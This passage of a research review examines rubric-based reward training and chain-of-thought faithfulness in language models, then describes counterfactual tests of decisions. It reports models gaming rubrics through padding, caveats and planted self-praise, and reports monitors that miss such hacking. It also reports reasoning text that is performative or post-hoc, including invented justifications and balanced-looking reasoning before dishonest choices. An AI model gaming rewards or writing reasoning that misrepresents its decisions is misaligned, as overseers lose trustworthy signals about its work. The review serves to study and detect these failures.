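Dropping the key advice and mentioning one extra medical term would therefore have raised the score. The rubric did contain criteria for the key advice, but each was one of many, and a model could make up for omitting the advice by earning easier points elsewhere.

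The damage depends heavily on the kind of task. In medicine, two judge models that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In creative and practical writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time, and in general dialogue they also leaned towards it. On scientific questions, one judge preferred the trained model and the other preferred the untrained one. Writing improved even though its rubrics also rewarded extra material, and the researchers don't know why.

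All of these experiments used small open models, and AI companies rarely publish the rubrics they use for their largest models. A larger model trained with a better verifier might lose less, although the 14- and 32-billion-parameter runs give little reason to expect that size alone will help.

### Criteria about alternatives, risks and caveats

These training rubrics mostly reward content rather than deliberation. In the set that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, nearly half the weight went to specific statements, such as an explanation of why a blood measurement falls in pregnancy. Another 18% went to lists, such as three symptoms. Most of the evidence above is therefore about models learning to mention facts, although a model could learn to mention alternatives and risks in the same way.

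Caveats are the closest match to box-ticking. Criteria asking for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, made up 8.4% of the weight. The trained model met 60.4% of them, up from 25.6%, the largest improvement for any type of criterion, but its safety rating from judges without the rubric fell slightly. Advice to see a doctor suits almost any medical question, so a model can learn to add it without considering the patient.

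*MoReBench* (2025) comes much closer to a real process rubric. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, whatever its conclusion, giving 23,018 criteria in all. About 39% reward identifying relevant considerations and assumptions, and 24% reward explaining how the considerations bear on one another. Fewer than one in ten carry a negative weight.

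To check that the rubrics did not favour a particular conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite answers to the same dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also report a score that corrects for length, because long answers have more chances to meet a criterion. An answer twice as long as another needs twice the ordinary score to get the same corrected score.

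*MoReBench* is a test, not a training rubric, but a later study, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), suggests what a model trained on it might learn most easily. For 100 of the dilemmas, models wrote an ordinary analysis and, as the philosophers had done, a list of criteria for judging one. A judge model then measured how much of the philosophers' rubric the analysis and the list each covered.

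| | Ordinary analysis | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | 54–58% | 81–86% |
| Three leading models | 68–72% | 84–89% |

Zhu and Lazar read this as good news because it shows that models know far more about a moral problem than their ordinary answers reveal. They also point out that reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible, and that organising them into a sound argument is a separate skill. The table supports both points. The small models score at least ten points below the leading ones on the analyses but almost the same on the lists. A weak model could therefore easily meet a criterion that rewards naming considerations, so meeting it would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as a sign of good reasoning.

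During training, other developers have added criteria about reasoning. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method in which a model compares answers from the model in training with answers from a baseline and turns the differences into new criteria. The most common new criteria included analysing the trade-offs between methods and handling uncertainty explicitly. The comparing model also has instructions to look for reward hacking, described as following the letter of the law and not its spirit, and to write criteria against it.

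No study seems to have trained a model on a rubric like *MoReBench*'s and then checked whether the considerations the model listed affected its recommendations. The closest evidence is about whether a model's reasoning text affects its answers at all.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried a remedy that takes one line of code. It removes a random part of the rubric at each training step before calculating the reward. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A model that has learned to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary to satisfy "well organised" gets no reward for doing so when that criterion is missing.

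They trained models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had a stronger judge mark answers to questions from a different source. The results below are for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Stronger judge's score | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best during training | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
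| Medicine, late in training | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best during training | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, late in training | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest gains across the three sizes were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the rest no longer covered everything that mattered.

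Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout did. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the best late score with dropout. But a developer can't identify the peak from the weak verifier's scores. They could identify it with occasional checks by a stronger judge or with the measure that Mahmoud and colleagues devised.

In the 8-billion-parameter science model, dropout helped most on criteria that call for some analysis. Late in training, the stronger judge passed 41.9% of criteria asking for comparisons and 52.4% of those asking for limitations without dropout, compared with 55.9% and 64.8% when half the criteria were dropped. The pass rate for criteria asking for examples was only about four points higher with dropout. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same setting gave slightly lower pass rates for comparisons and limitations. Each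 condition was a single training run, so differences of this size between criteria may not replicate.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before a model finds them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric. If a judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer says Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revised rubric also checks where Paris is.

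The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one pass and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repairs barely increased the number of criteria, so the improvement came from better criteria.

Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer. A reviewer could test a process rubric by hand in the same way, by trying to write a worthless memo that gets full marks.

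Training with the repaired rubrics produced the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by small margins. For the smallest model, the length-corrected win rate was 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival and 15.6% before training. The researchers did not measure exploitation directly, so these results are only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced reward hacking. The method also relies on a judge model to recognise bad answers, and if the judge misses a defect, the loophole stays in the rubric.

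### Negative criteria and criteria that must hold together

Because presence criteria carry so much of the weight, an obvious remedy is to penalise more. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention an earlier project that added a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, which made more work for the rubric writers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing targeted negative criteria next.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the clearest measurement. It grouped related criteria so that an answer earned the group's points only if it met all of them, and it added a failure clause to each group that cancelled those points for faults such as delaying urgent care. Before training, these two changes together moved the reward for recommending a needless high-risk test from +0.3 to −5.8. The effect on the trained model was smaller.

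| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter medical model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion scored separately and added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria in groups, with no rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
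| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Grouping produced most of the improvement. Asking the verifier for one overall score worked equally well, consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' better results from overall scores. Shorter answers barely helped, so length was mostly a symptom. None of the changes restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level, although that model's cautious answers met fewer of the coverage criteria.

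The knee example shows why grouping isn't a complete solution. Suppose "names two alternatives", "states a risk for each" and the absence of false claims form one group worth 8 points, and the caveat is scored separately. The padded answer fails the group because of its false claim and scores 0.2. The careful answer fails it because it gives no risks, and scores 0. If the alternatives and the absence of false claims form one group, and the risks and caveat form another, both answers score 0.5. Either grouping removes the padded answer's large advantage, but neither gives the careful answer the higher score.

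### Planting a known bias

Reward hacking is hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows exactly when it starts or which weakness in the verifier caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant the weakness themselves in CHERRL, a test environment described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge marks each answer as usual, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format, and praise for the answer itself. Because the researchers record the ordinary score separately, they can see when the bonus starts to drive the training.

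The experiments tested the four features on medical questions and on an instruction-following task. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. The features that good answers were least likely to contain took longest to appear. Self-praise was the slowest in both tasks but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a planted bias 47.4, and the one rewarded for self-praise 36.1.

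Self-praise is the planted feature most like performative deliberation, because calling an answer thorough within the answer itself is like filling a statement of reasons with "noted" and "considered". Training a model with a verifier that rewards such phrases even slightly could lead it to write them.

CHERRL lets researchers measure how well a detector finds reward hacking, but doesn't prevent it. The best detector, an AI agent that compared answers from early and late in training, estimated when the hacking began to within about 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors that judged each step's output in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six, and letting them see the reward didn't help. A single answer with a bulleted summary or a confident closing line can look normal, but the pattern becomes visible when someone compares it with what the same model wrote a few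 hundred steps earlier.

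## Reasoning text that does not drive a language model's answer

The rubrics in those experiments scored the answer that a model gives its user. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and can run to thousands of words. It often looks like careful deliberation, in which the model tries a method, writes "wait", considers other options and rechecks its arithmetic.

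Developers often don't grade reasoning text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes standard reasoning models as trained on results, although it adds that the rewards for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, were more elaborate. Listing alternatives in the reasoning therefore earns no reward by itself. But when the answer is right, training makes all the text before it more likely, including unneeded steps, so these can build up without any process rubric. If developers did reward how the reasoning looks, as some rubrics reward how an answer looks, the text could become even less informative.

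### Reading the answer early

Boppana and colleagues wanted to compare the point at which a model has in effect settled on its answer with the point at which a reader could tell. They gave two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, multiple-choice questions with four options. They cut each reasoning text off at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final choice from the part before the cut.

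One was a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each word. The probe learned to predict which option the model would finally choose, whether or not that option was correct. Probes using the activations for a single word did no better than chance, so the researchers used one that combines activations from all the text so far.

Another method was forced early answering, in which the researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning and made it pick an option at once. The third was a monitor, a separate model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read only the text so far and reported which option the reasoning model had settled on. The monitor could also reply that the text didn't show a choice yet, which gave it less reason to work out the answer itself.

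If a probe and a forced answer both reveal the final choice long before the monitor can, the model has already settled on an answer while its reasoning text still reads as undecided. This happened on MMLU-Redux, a set of fairly easy questions that mostly test recall. On the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

The researchers measured this by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rises as the reasoning goes on. A value near 0 means that each new stretch of text adds as much to the probe's accuracy as to the monitor's. The value is large when the probe is already near its maximum accuracy and only the monitor is still catching up.

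| Gap measure | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy recall questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science questions | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy recall questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science questions | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The clean split between easy and hard questions appeared in DeepSeek-R1 but not in GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's gap on hard questions was still about half its gap on easy ones, so part of its reasoning text was for show even on hard questions.

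On an easy question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. On a question about Python 3, the probe first favoured the answer that would have been right in Python 2. The model then wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's reading changed along with the text.

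Settling on an answer early is fine when a question needs no deliberation, such as naming the capital of France. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence cut the text by 68% on easy questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. Which questions are easy also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, probes on smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 could read the final choice only later in the text.

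### Choices that precede the first word

A model's decision to act can be detected just as early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. They trained probes on activations from two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the first word of reasoning. On both of their benchmarks, the probes separated the two choices with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

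The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. Their predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time. The reasoning may still have changed some decisions, and many of the others were probably obvious from the request, since a model with no suitable tool has little to think about.

The researchers then tried to change the decision directly through activation steering. They took the average difference in activations between cases that ended in a tool call and cases that didn't, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted the difference. Steering of similar strength in an unrelated direction reversed none.

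What the models wrote afterwards looks a lot like after-the-fact justification. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two judge models classified such responses. In 58 reversed decisions of this kind, they agreed that the model had invented facts or intentions 53 times and dismissed an obstacle the other five.

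Steering also worked better on Qwen3-4B when it reasoned than when it answered straight away, so the reasoning gave little protection against steering in the wrong direction. The researchers kept steering while the model was writing, which affected the reasoning as well as whatever came before it. This weakens the claim that the early decision drives everything after it.

### Scoring one step at a time

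A reasoning text can contain both steps that affect the model's answer and steps that don't. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore scored each step separately with a True-Thinking Score, which estimates how much the step affects the answer.

To compute it, they cut the reasoning off right after the step and add the words "The final result is". They record the probability the model then gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning. They repeat this after slightly changing the numbers in the step, in everything before the step, or in both. Suppose the step is one that rechecks a sum, and the four probabilities come out like this:

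| | Step as written | Step with changed numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps as written | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps with changed numbers | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The score is the average of the two differences, ignoring their signs:

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16

The top row measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier work is correct, and here it hardly does. The bottom row measures whether the step can move the model towards the step's answer when the earlier work is wrong, and here it can. A score based on the top row alone would dismiss every good double-check, because a check adds nothing when the work it checks is correct. If the score ignores the signs, a mistaken step that misleads the model counts as much as a helpful one, since the model used both.

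Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if changing it moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. All three models date from 2026, and Kimi-K2.6 is among the largest open models. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one kind of failure, after the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers, the model's own check still contained the right result, but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer.

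The score seems to identify which steps matter to the answer. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on reasoning shortened this way. It still solved 88% of the test problems, using 488 tokens (word pieces) instead of 732. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but it is one third.

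Changing the numbers in a reasoning step works much better for arithmetic than for argument. The method also forces an answer straight after the step, so it misses steps that affect the answer by shaping what the model writes next. For example, a remark that there may be a simpler way can lead to the right answer fifty lines later and still score close to zero.

### Checks that confirm the first answer

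Reasoning models often keep generating text after they reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 reasoning texts from each of eight models on five sets of mathematical problems. Another model marked each place where a text reached a candidate answer, and human readers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted the text between consecutive candidate answers as a reflection.

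Over 90% of reflections did not change the answer. For most models, less than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model whose first answer is usually right should confirm it most of the time. A better measure is how often the model corrects a wrong first answer. If a model gets 70% of its first answers right and reflection raises that to 73%, it has corrected a net one in ten of its errors. That is some improvement, but a small one for reflection that takes up to half of the text. Kang and colleagues also found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what a careful person would do.

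In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 277,000 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 types, such as checking a result, finding the cause of an error and changing strategy. Checking was common, but finding causes or changing strategy was much rarer. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing their formatting. QwQ, another open model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

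The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct itself. They cut the reasoning off after the first wrong answer and prompted for a fuller reflection, with instructions and examples that covered what had gone wrong, what might have happened otherwise and how to change course. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, so they could check their work much better than they normally did. But because the test included only wrong answers, it doesn't show how often the same prompt would lead a model to abandon a right one.

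Checks that do not change a model's answer may still be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning texts cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better reflection. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several ways to solve the same problem.

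### Real doubt and an unchanged answer

Some evidence suggests that reasoning text can reflect real changes in a model's belief. Boppana and colleagues also had a model mark the places where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. According to their abstract, these appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large shift in belief. If so, a "wait" in the text would be a reliable sign of doubt.

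Their figures support a weaker claim. In 215 of 522 responses to easy questions, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that. Those responses had about 20 turning points per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the others. Turning points were therefore about 2.25 times as common where the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point. This likelihood ratio falls between the two for a list of alternatives in the hundred memos, before and after the list earned credit.

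The timing was less regular. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading. For GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the shift. The patterns changed when the researchers altered how many steps they looked ahead, so we can't tell from these results whether the written second thought causes the change or reflects it.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how doubt can be real while the checking achieves so little. In three open models with 32 billion parameters each, 84–89% of reasoning texts contained only one distinct answer, but the model reached it five to nine times on average before stopping. After each answer except the last, the next word was "wait", "but", "hmm" or something similar at least half the time.

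At these points, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then steered the models using the difference in activations between high and low ratings. Steering towards confidence after an answer made the models restate it about four fewer times and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. Steering away from confidence added nearly five restatements and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy barely changed either way.

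Doubt in the activations can therefore produce second thoughts in the text, which fits the finding that turning points are more common where the probe's output fluctuates. Those second thoughts mostly lead back to the same answer, which fits the finding that reflections confirm. Whether this rechecking serves a purpose depends on whether the model would have corrected the answer if it had been wrong. The repairs that Chen and colleagues counted suggest that the models would often have left a wrong answer in place.

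Confidence and stopping were weakly correlated (about 0.2) in unsteered text, so doubt is only part of what keeps a model writing.

### Before and after the turning point

The position of a second thought in the text also matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4, a Google model from 2026, by cutting off each reasoning text after each sentence in turn and making the model answer. In most texts, the probability of the final answer stayed low and then jumped at a single sentence, which the paper calls the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the biggest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next biggest.

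Before the boundary, the model strongly favoured rival answers in many texts and then dropped them. These rivals tended to be the same across different texts for the same problem, so they were not random. After the boundary, the model often questioned or rechecked its answer, but this had little effect on the result.

To test this, the researchers randomly changed a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard competition problems and then forced an answer.

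| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The design of the comparison somewhat favours the researchers' conclusion. When they changed the later numbers, the model could still read all of its earlier working, but when they changed the earlier numbers, they removed the later text. Even so, at 50%, changes to the later text altered more than a quarter of the answers, so that text does have some effect.

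The boundary came after 13–23% of the text for Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the question, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*, by Boppana and colleagues. However, Scalena and colleagues left out texts in which the model could answer correctly without any reasoning, and those texts made easy questions look so performative in *Reasoning Theater*. Difficulty may largely determine whether a model needs to reason at all, while its training may determine how long it keeps writing after the needed reasoning is done.

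### What these methods can miss

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may be detecting only the next word, because the activations just before a word must contain whatever produces it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on invented puzzles in which models wrote about several candidates before answering. Just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, against 23% by chance, but the final answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. About sixteen words before the answer appeared, the probe still couldn't identify it, but one token before, it did so 86% of the time.

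Han and colleagues also found a counterexample when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions from MMLU. A probe that took in all the reasoning so far predicted the final answer much better than the next candidate. This set-up is closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, whose forced answers also agreed with their probes. The objection is also weaker for the tool calls, because the probes predicted those choices hundreds of words before the call. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe at the same time, so they couldn't tell which change reversed the result.

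A different problem with tests that alter finished reasoning is that they can make steps look unnecessary when the model needed them to reach its answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) compares how small Qwen models produce reasoning with how they reread it. When the researchers stopped the models after each step of grade-school mathematics problems, the right answer was rarely available early and became available gradually, so the steps were contributing to the answer. But when given a finished chain, the same models tended to copy the answer stated in it without retracing the steps.

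Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. This may be because later steps are more likely to state the answer outright, and a model that copies stated answers will do so even when the earlier numbers are wrong.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a simpler check. It cuts reasoning texts into tenths and measures how likely the model is to give its final answer after each one. In nearly all the models trained for the paper, this probability rose as the text got longer, and the paper concludes that the models were using their reasoning. The result is evidence against the idea that reasoning text is generally for show. It doesn't rule out stretches of text that have no effect on the answer, because an average over many questions can rise smoothly even if each text contains one sudden jump followed by fifty lines of rechecking.

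### Decisions with a trade-off

Process rubrics are most useful for questions that don't have one right answer, as mathematical problems do. The closest case among these studies is a model's choice between helping with a request and refusing it, where being too strict and being too lenient both have drawbacks. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied this choice in four open models. A probe on the activations at the first word of reasoning predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%, compared with 50% for guessing, while the word itself was almost no help in predicting it.

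Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts changed sides at least once, for example from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards helping. The researchers generated 100 final responses from the point before each change and 100 from the point after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes made no statistically significant difference to the outcome, and about three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome. The few significant changes nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text implied.

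Many requests are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, so an early decision is often reasonable. But turning on reasoning didn't make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Ri and colleagues also tested training methods that teach models to write out safety considerations. These methods mostly changed how often a model refused and didn't consistently add swings that affected the outcome.

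Results from moral dilemmas are more hopeful. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models choices in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning had a larger effect.

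The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash predict choices from a Google model's reasoning, cut off before it revealed the decision. Gemini correctly predicted 97% of the honest choices and 53% of the dishonest ones. It predicted dishonesty for only 3% of the honest cases, so its predictions of dishonesty were rarely wrong. The reasoning was therefore more informative than the researchers suggest when they describe the 53% as no better than chance. In many of the dishonest cases Gemini missed, the reasoning read like a balanced survey of the pros and cons, with no sign of the dishonest recommendation that followed.

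Yuan and colleagues suspect that the content of the reasoning only partly explains why it helps models choose honestly. Rewording the question or running the model again often reversed dishonest choices, while honest choices mostly stayed the same. Writing almost anything for a while might therefore move a model away from a dishonest choice. If so, writing the text would influence the decision but the pros and cons listed in it would not, and a reader would wrongly credit them.

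*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides evidence that the content of reasoning does matter. It tested models that act against their own moral judgement under pressure. Thinking about what was at stake moved their choices back towards that judgement more than an unrelated task of the same length did. For OLMo-3, it lowered the probability of the norm-breaking choice by about 8 percentage points more than the unrelated task did, even though the word limit cut most of the reasoning short. Just naming the norm had about a third of the effect of reasoning.

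Open-ended work is harder still. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight leading models of the time to write new trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, like the puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Only 59 of 256 first attempts met the rules. The models then explained what had gone wrong and tried again. After 97 of the 120 failures that the researchers could classify, the model made the same kind of mistake again, such as copying an existing puzzle. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but a second attempt could raise it even without reflection. Models marketed for their reasoning gained no more than the others. Other models did the marking and agreed only moderately with human markers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

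Nearly all the studies that looked inside a model used open models, many of them from 2025, and most of the tasks were mathematics, multiple choice or tool calls. Researchers need a model's activations to use a probe and its unedited reasoning for the other methods, and companies don't usually release either for their strongest systems. They wouldn't need either one to change a consideration in the case itself and see whether the decision changes.

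The high share of decorative steps in Kimi-K2.6 and the early settling in Gemma 4 suggest that 2026 models still write a good deal of reasoning that does not drive their answers. But there are signs of change. When Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer model than DeepSeek-R1, they found that it monitored its own work more effectively.

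## Tests of whether the stated considerations were weighed

In a counterfactual test, an evaluator changes one fact in a case and checks whether the decision changes. The evaluator doesn't need to know what goes on inside the decision maker, and the test works on any model that will answer the same question repeatedly. It is good for finding steps that have no effect on the decision, but detecting false records and after-the-fact reasons requires other evidence.

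Suppose a purchasing manager writes a memo recommending supplier A over supplier B. A would save the company $100,000, but if A fails to deliver, the company loses $500,000. The memo has a paragraph about this risk and a line reporting that the manager phoned three of A's customers.

| What might be wrong | In this memo | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False record | The manager never phoned the customers | Phone records, or a call to the customers |
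| Idle step | No level of risk would have changed the choice | A rerun of the decision with a different risk |
| After-the-fact reasons | The manager chose A on Monday and thought of the reasons on Friday | Dated drafts and emails |

Passing one test is only weak evidence of passing the others. Phone records could confirm the calls even if nothing the customers said would have changed the decision, and a manager who takes the risk of failure seriously might still have invented the calls. Dates can be strong evidence, as in the court cases about the cancelled visas and the census question, but a dated draft shows only when someone wrote a reason down, which may be well after they thought of it. For a language model, probes and forced early answers serve roughly the same purpose as dated drafts.

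### Watching people work

Direct observation is the best evidence that a record is false, but it is hard to arrange. Berdahl and Schriger (2020), in *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation*, describe the difficulties of observing the emergency residents whose notes Berdahl and colleagues checked. Audio alone would have missed the physical examination. Video needed at least two camera angles, and the researchers feared that patients with embarrassing complaints would refuse. The American College of Emergency Physicians opposes using actors posing as patients, who might delay care for critically ill patients. Physicians would have been expensive observers, and the residents might have behaved differently in front of them. The team therefore used undergraduates from a student research group of about 100.

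Data collection took nearly two years, during which the researchers had to hide the study's purpose from almost everyone at the hospitals. Several residents asked what they were "really studying". When the residents learned the purpose, some felt betrayed and others feared legal trouble. One mentor had warned Berdahl that the study would be "career suicide". An evaluator who wants to check records every year needs a less laborious and more open method.

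For some items, the medical record is a fair guide to what the clinician did. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* covers studies that compared medical records with observation, recordings or actors' reports. One of these studies checked three items against audio recordings.

| | Recorded when the doctor did it | Left out when the doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
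| Blood pressure measurement | 83% | 93% |
| Advice to stop smoking | 31% | 99% |
| Alcohol counselling | 29% | 100% |

These records rarely listed counselling that had not happened, but they omitted most of the counselling that had. The emergency notes instead recorded more than was done, perhaps because a template that inserts a normal ear examination doesn't usually insert counselling about drinking. If so, observers' time is best spent on the entries that a template or payment rule makes easy to produce.

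### Rerunning the supplier memo

A language model is easier to test than a manager because each run can start afresh. Suppose a model wrote the memo from a file that puts A's chance of failure at 2%. If B is certain to deliver, A's expected advantage in dollars is

100,000 − p × 500,000

where p is the chance that A fails. At 2% A is worth 90,000 more than B, and at 30% it is worth 50,000 less. The two are equal at 20%, the break-even point.

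The evaluator changes the 2% to 30% wherever it appears in the file and runs the model 20 times. As a control, the evaluator also runs it 20 times with the risk still at 2% and an irrelevant edit, such as a new name for A's sales representative. Models don't always give the same answer twice, and the control shows how often this one switches suppliers when nothing relevant has changed.

| | Switched to B when the risk rose to 30% | Switched to B after an irrelevant edit |
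|---|---|---|
| Model X | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Model Y | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The failure risk clearly influences Model X. If it had no effect, chance would put at least 17 of the 19 switches on the risk side about once in 2,700 experiments. For Model Y, chance would put at least three of the five switches there half the time, so there is no sign that the risk affected its choice, however well it may have written about suppliers that fail. Without the control, an evaluator might have taken the three switches as a sign that Model Y sometimes weighs the risk. Three switches in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 38%, so it may still do so occasionally.

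Tests on people also need a control for inconsistency. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* reports a study in which the psychologist Mandeep Dhami gave more than 80 magistrates 27 invented bail cases, plus duplicates of seven of them with only the name changed. More than two-thirds of the magistrates contradicted themselves on at least one pair. If all the magistrates were equally inconsistent, that implies a rate of about one pair in seven, a little worse than the two models' 2 in 20.

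The jump from 2% to 30% shows only that Model X responds to risk. To see whether it weighs the risk against the saving, the evaluator can try values on both sides of the 20% break-even point, such as 10%, 18% and 25%. A model that drops A at 10% may just be reacting to a number that looks alarming, since A is still worth $50,000 more on average at that risk. But that break-even point applies only if the company cares about nothing but average gains. A small firm that would go bankrupt from a $500,000 loss should drop A at a risk well below 20%.

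A risk that the decision maker rightly judged to be minor won't reverse the decision. If the evaluator raises A's risk from 2% to 4%, A is still worth $80,000 more, so a model that stays with A has done nothing wrong. If failure cost only $50,000, no failure rate could make B the better choice. The evaluator therefore has to work out roughly where the decision should change before drawing conclusions from a model's failure to change it. That is easy with two suppliers and a formula, but much harder for the town's flood wall or a moral dilemma.

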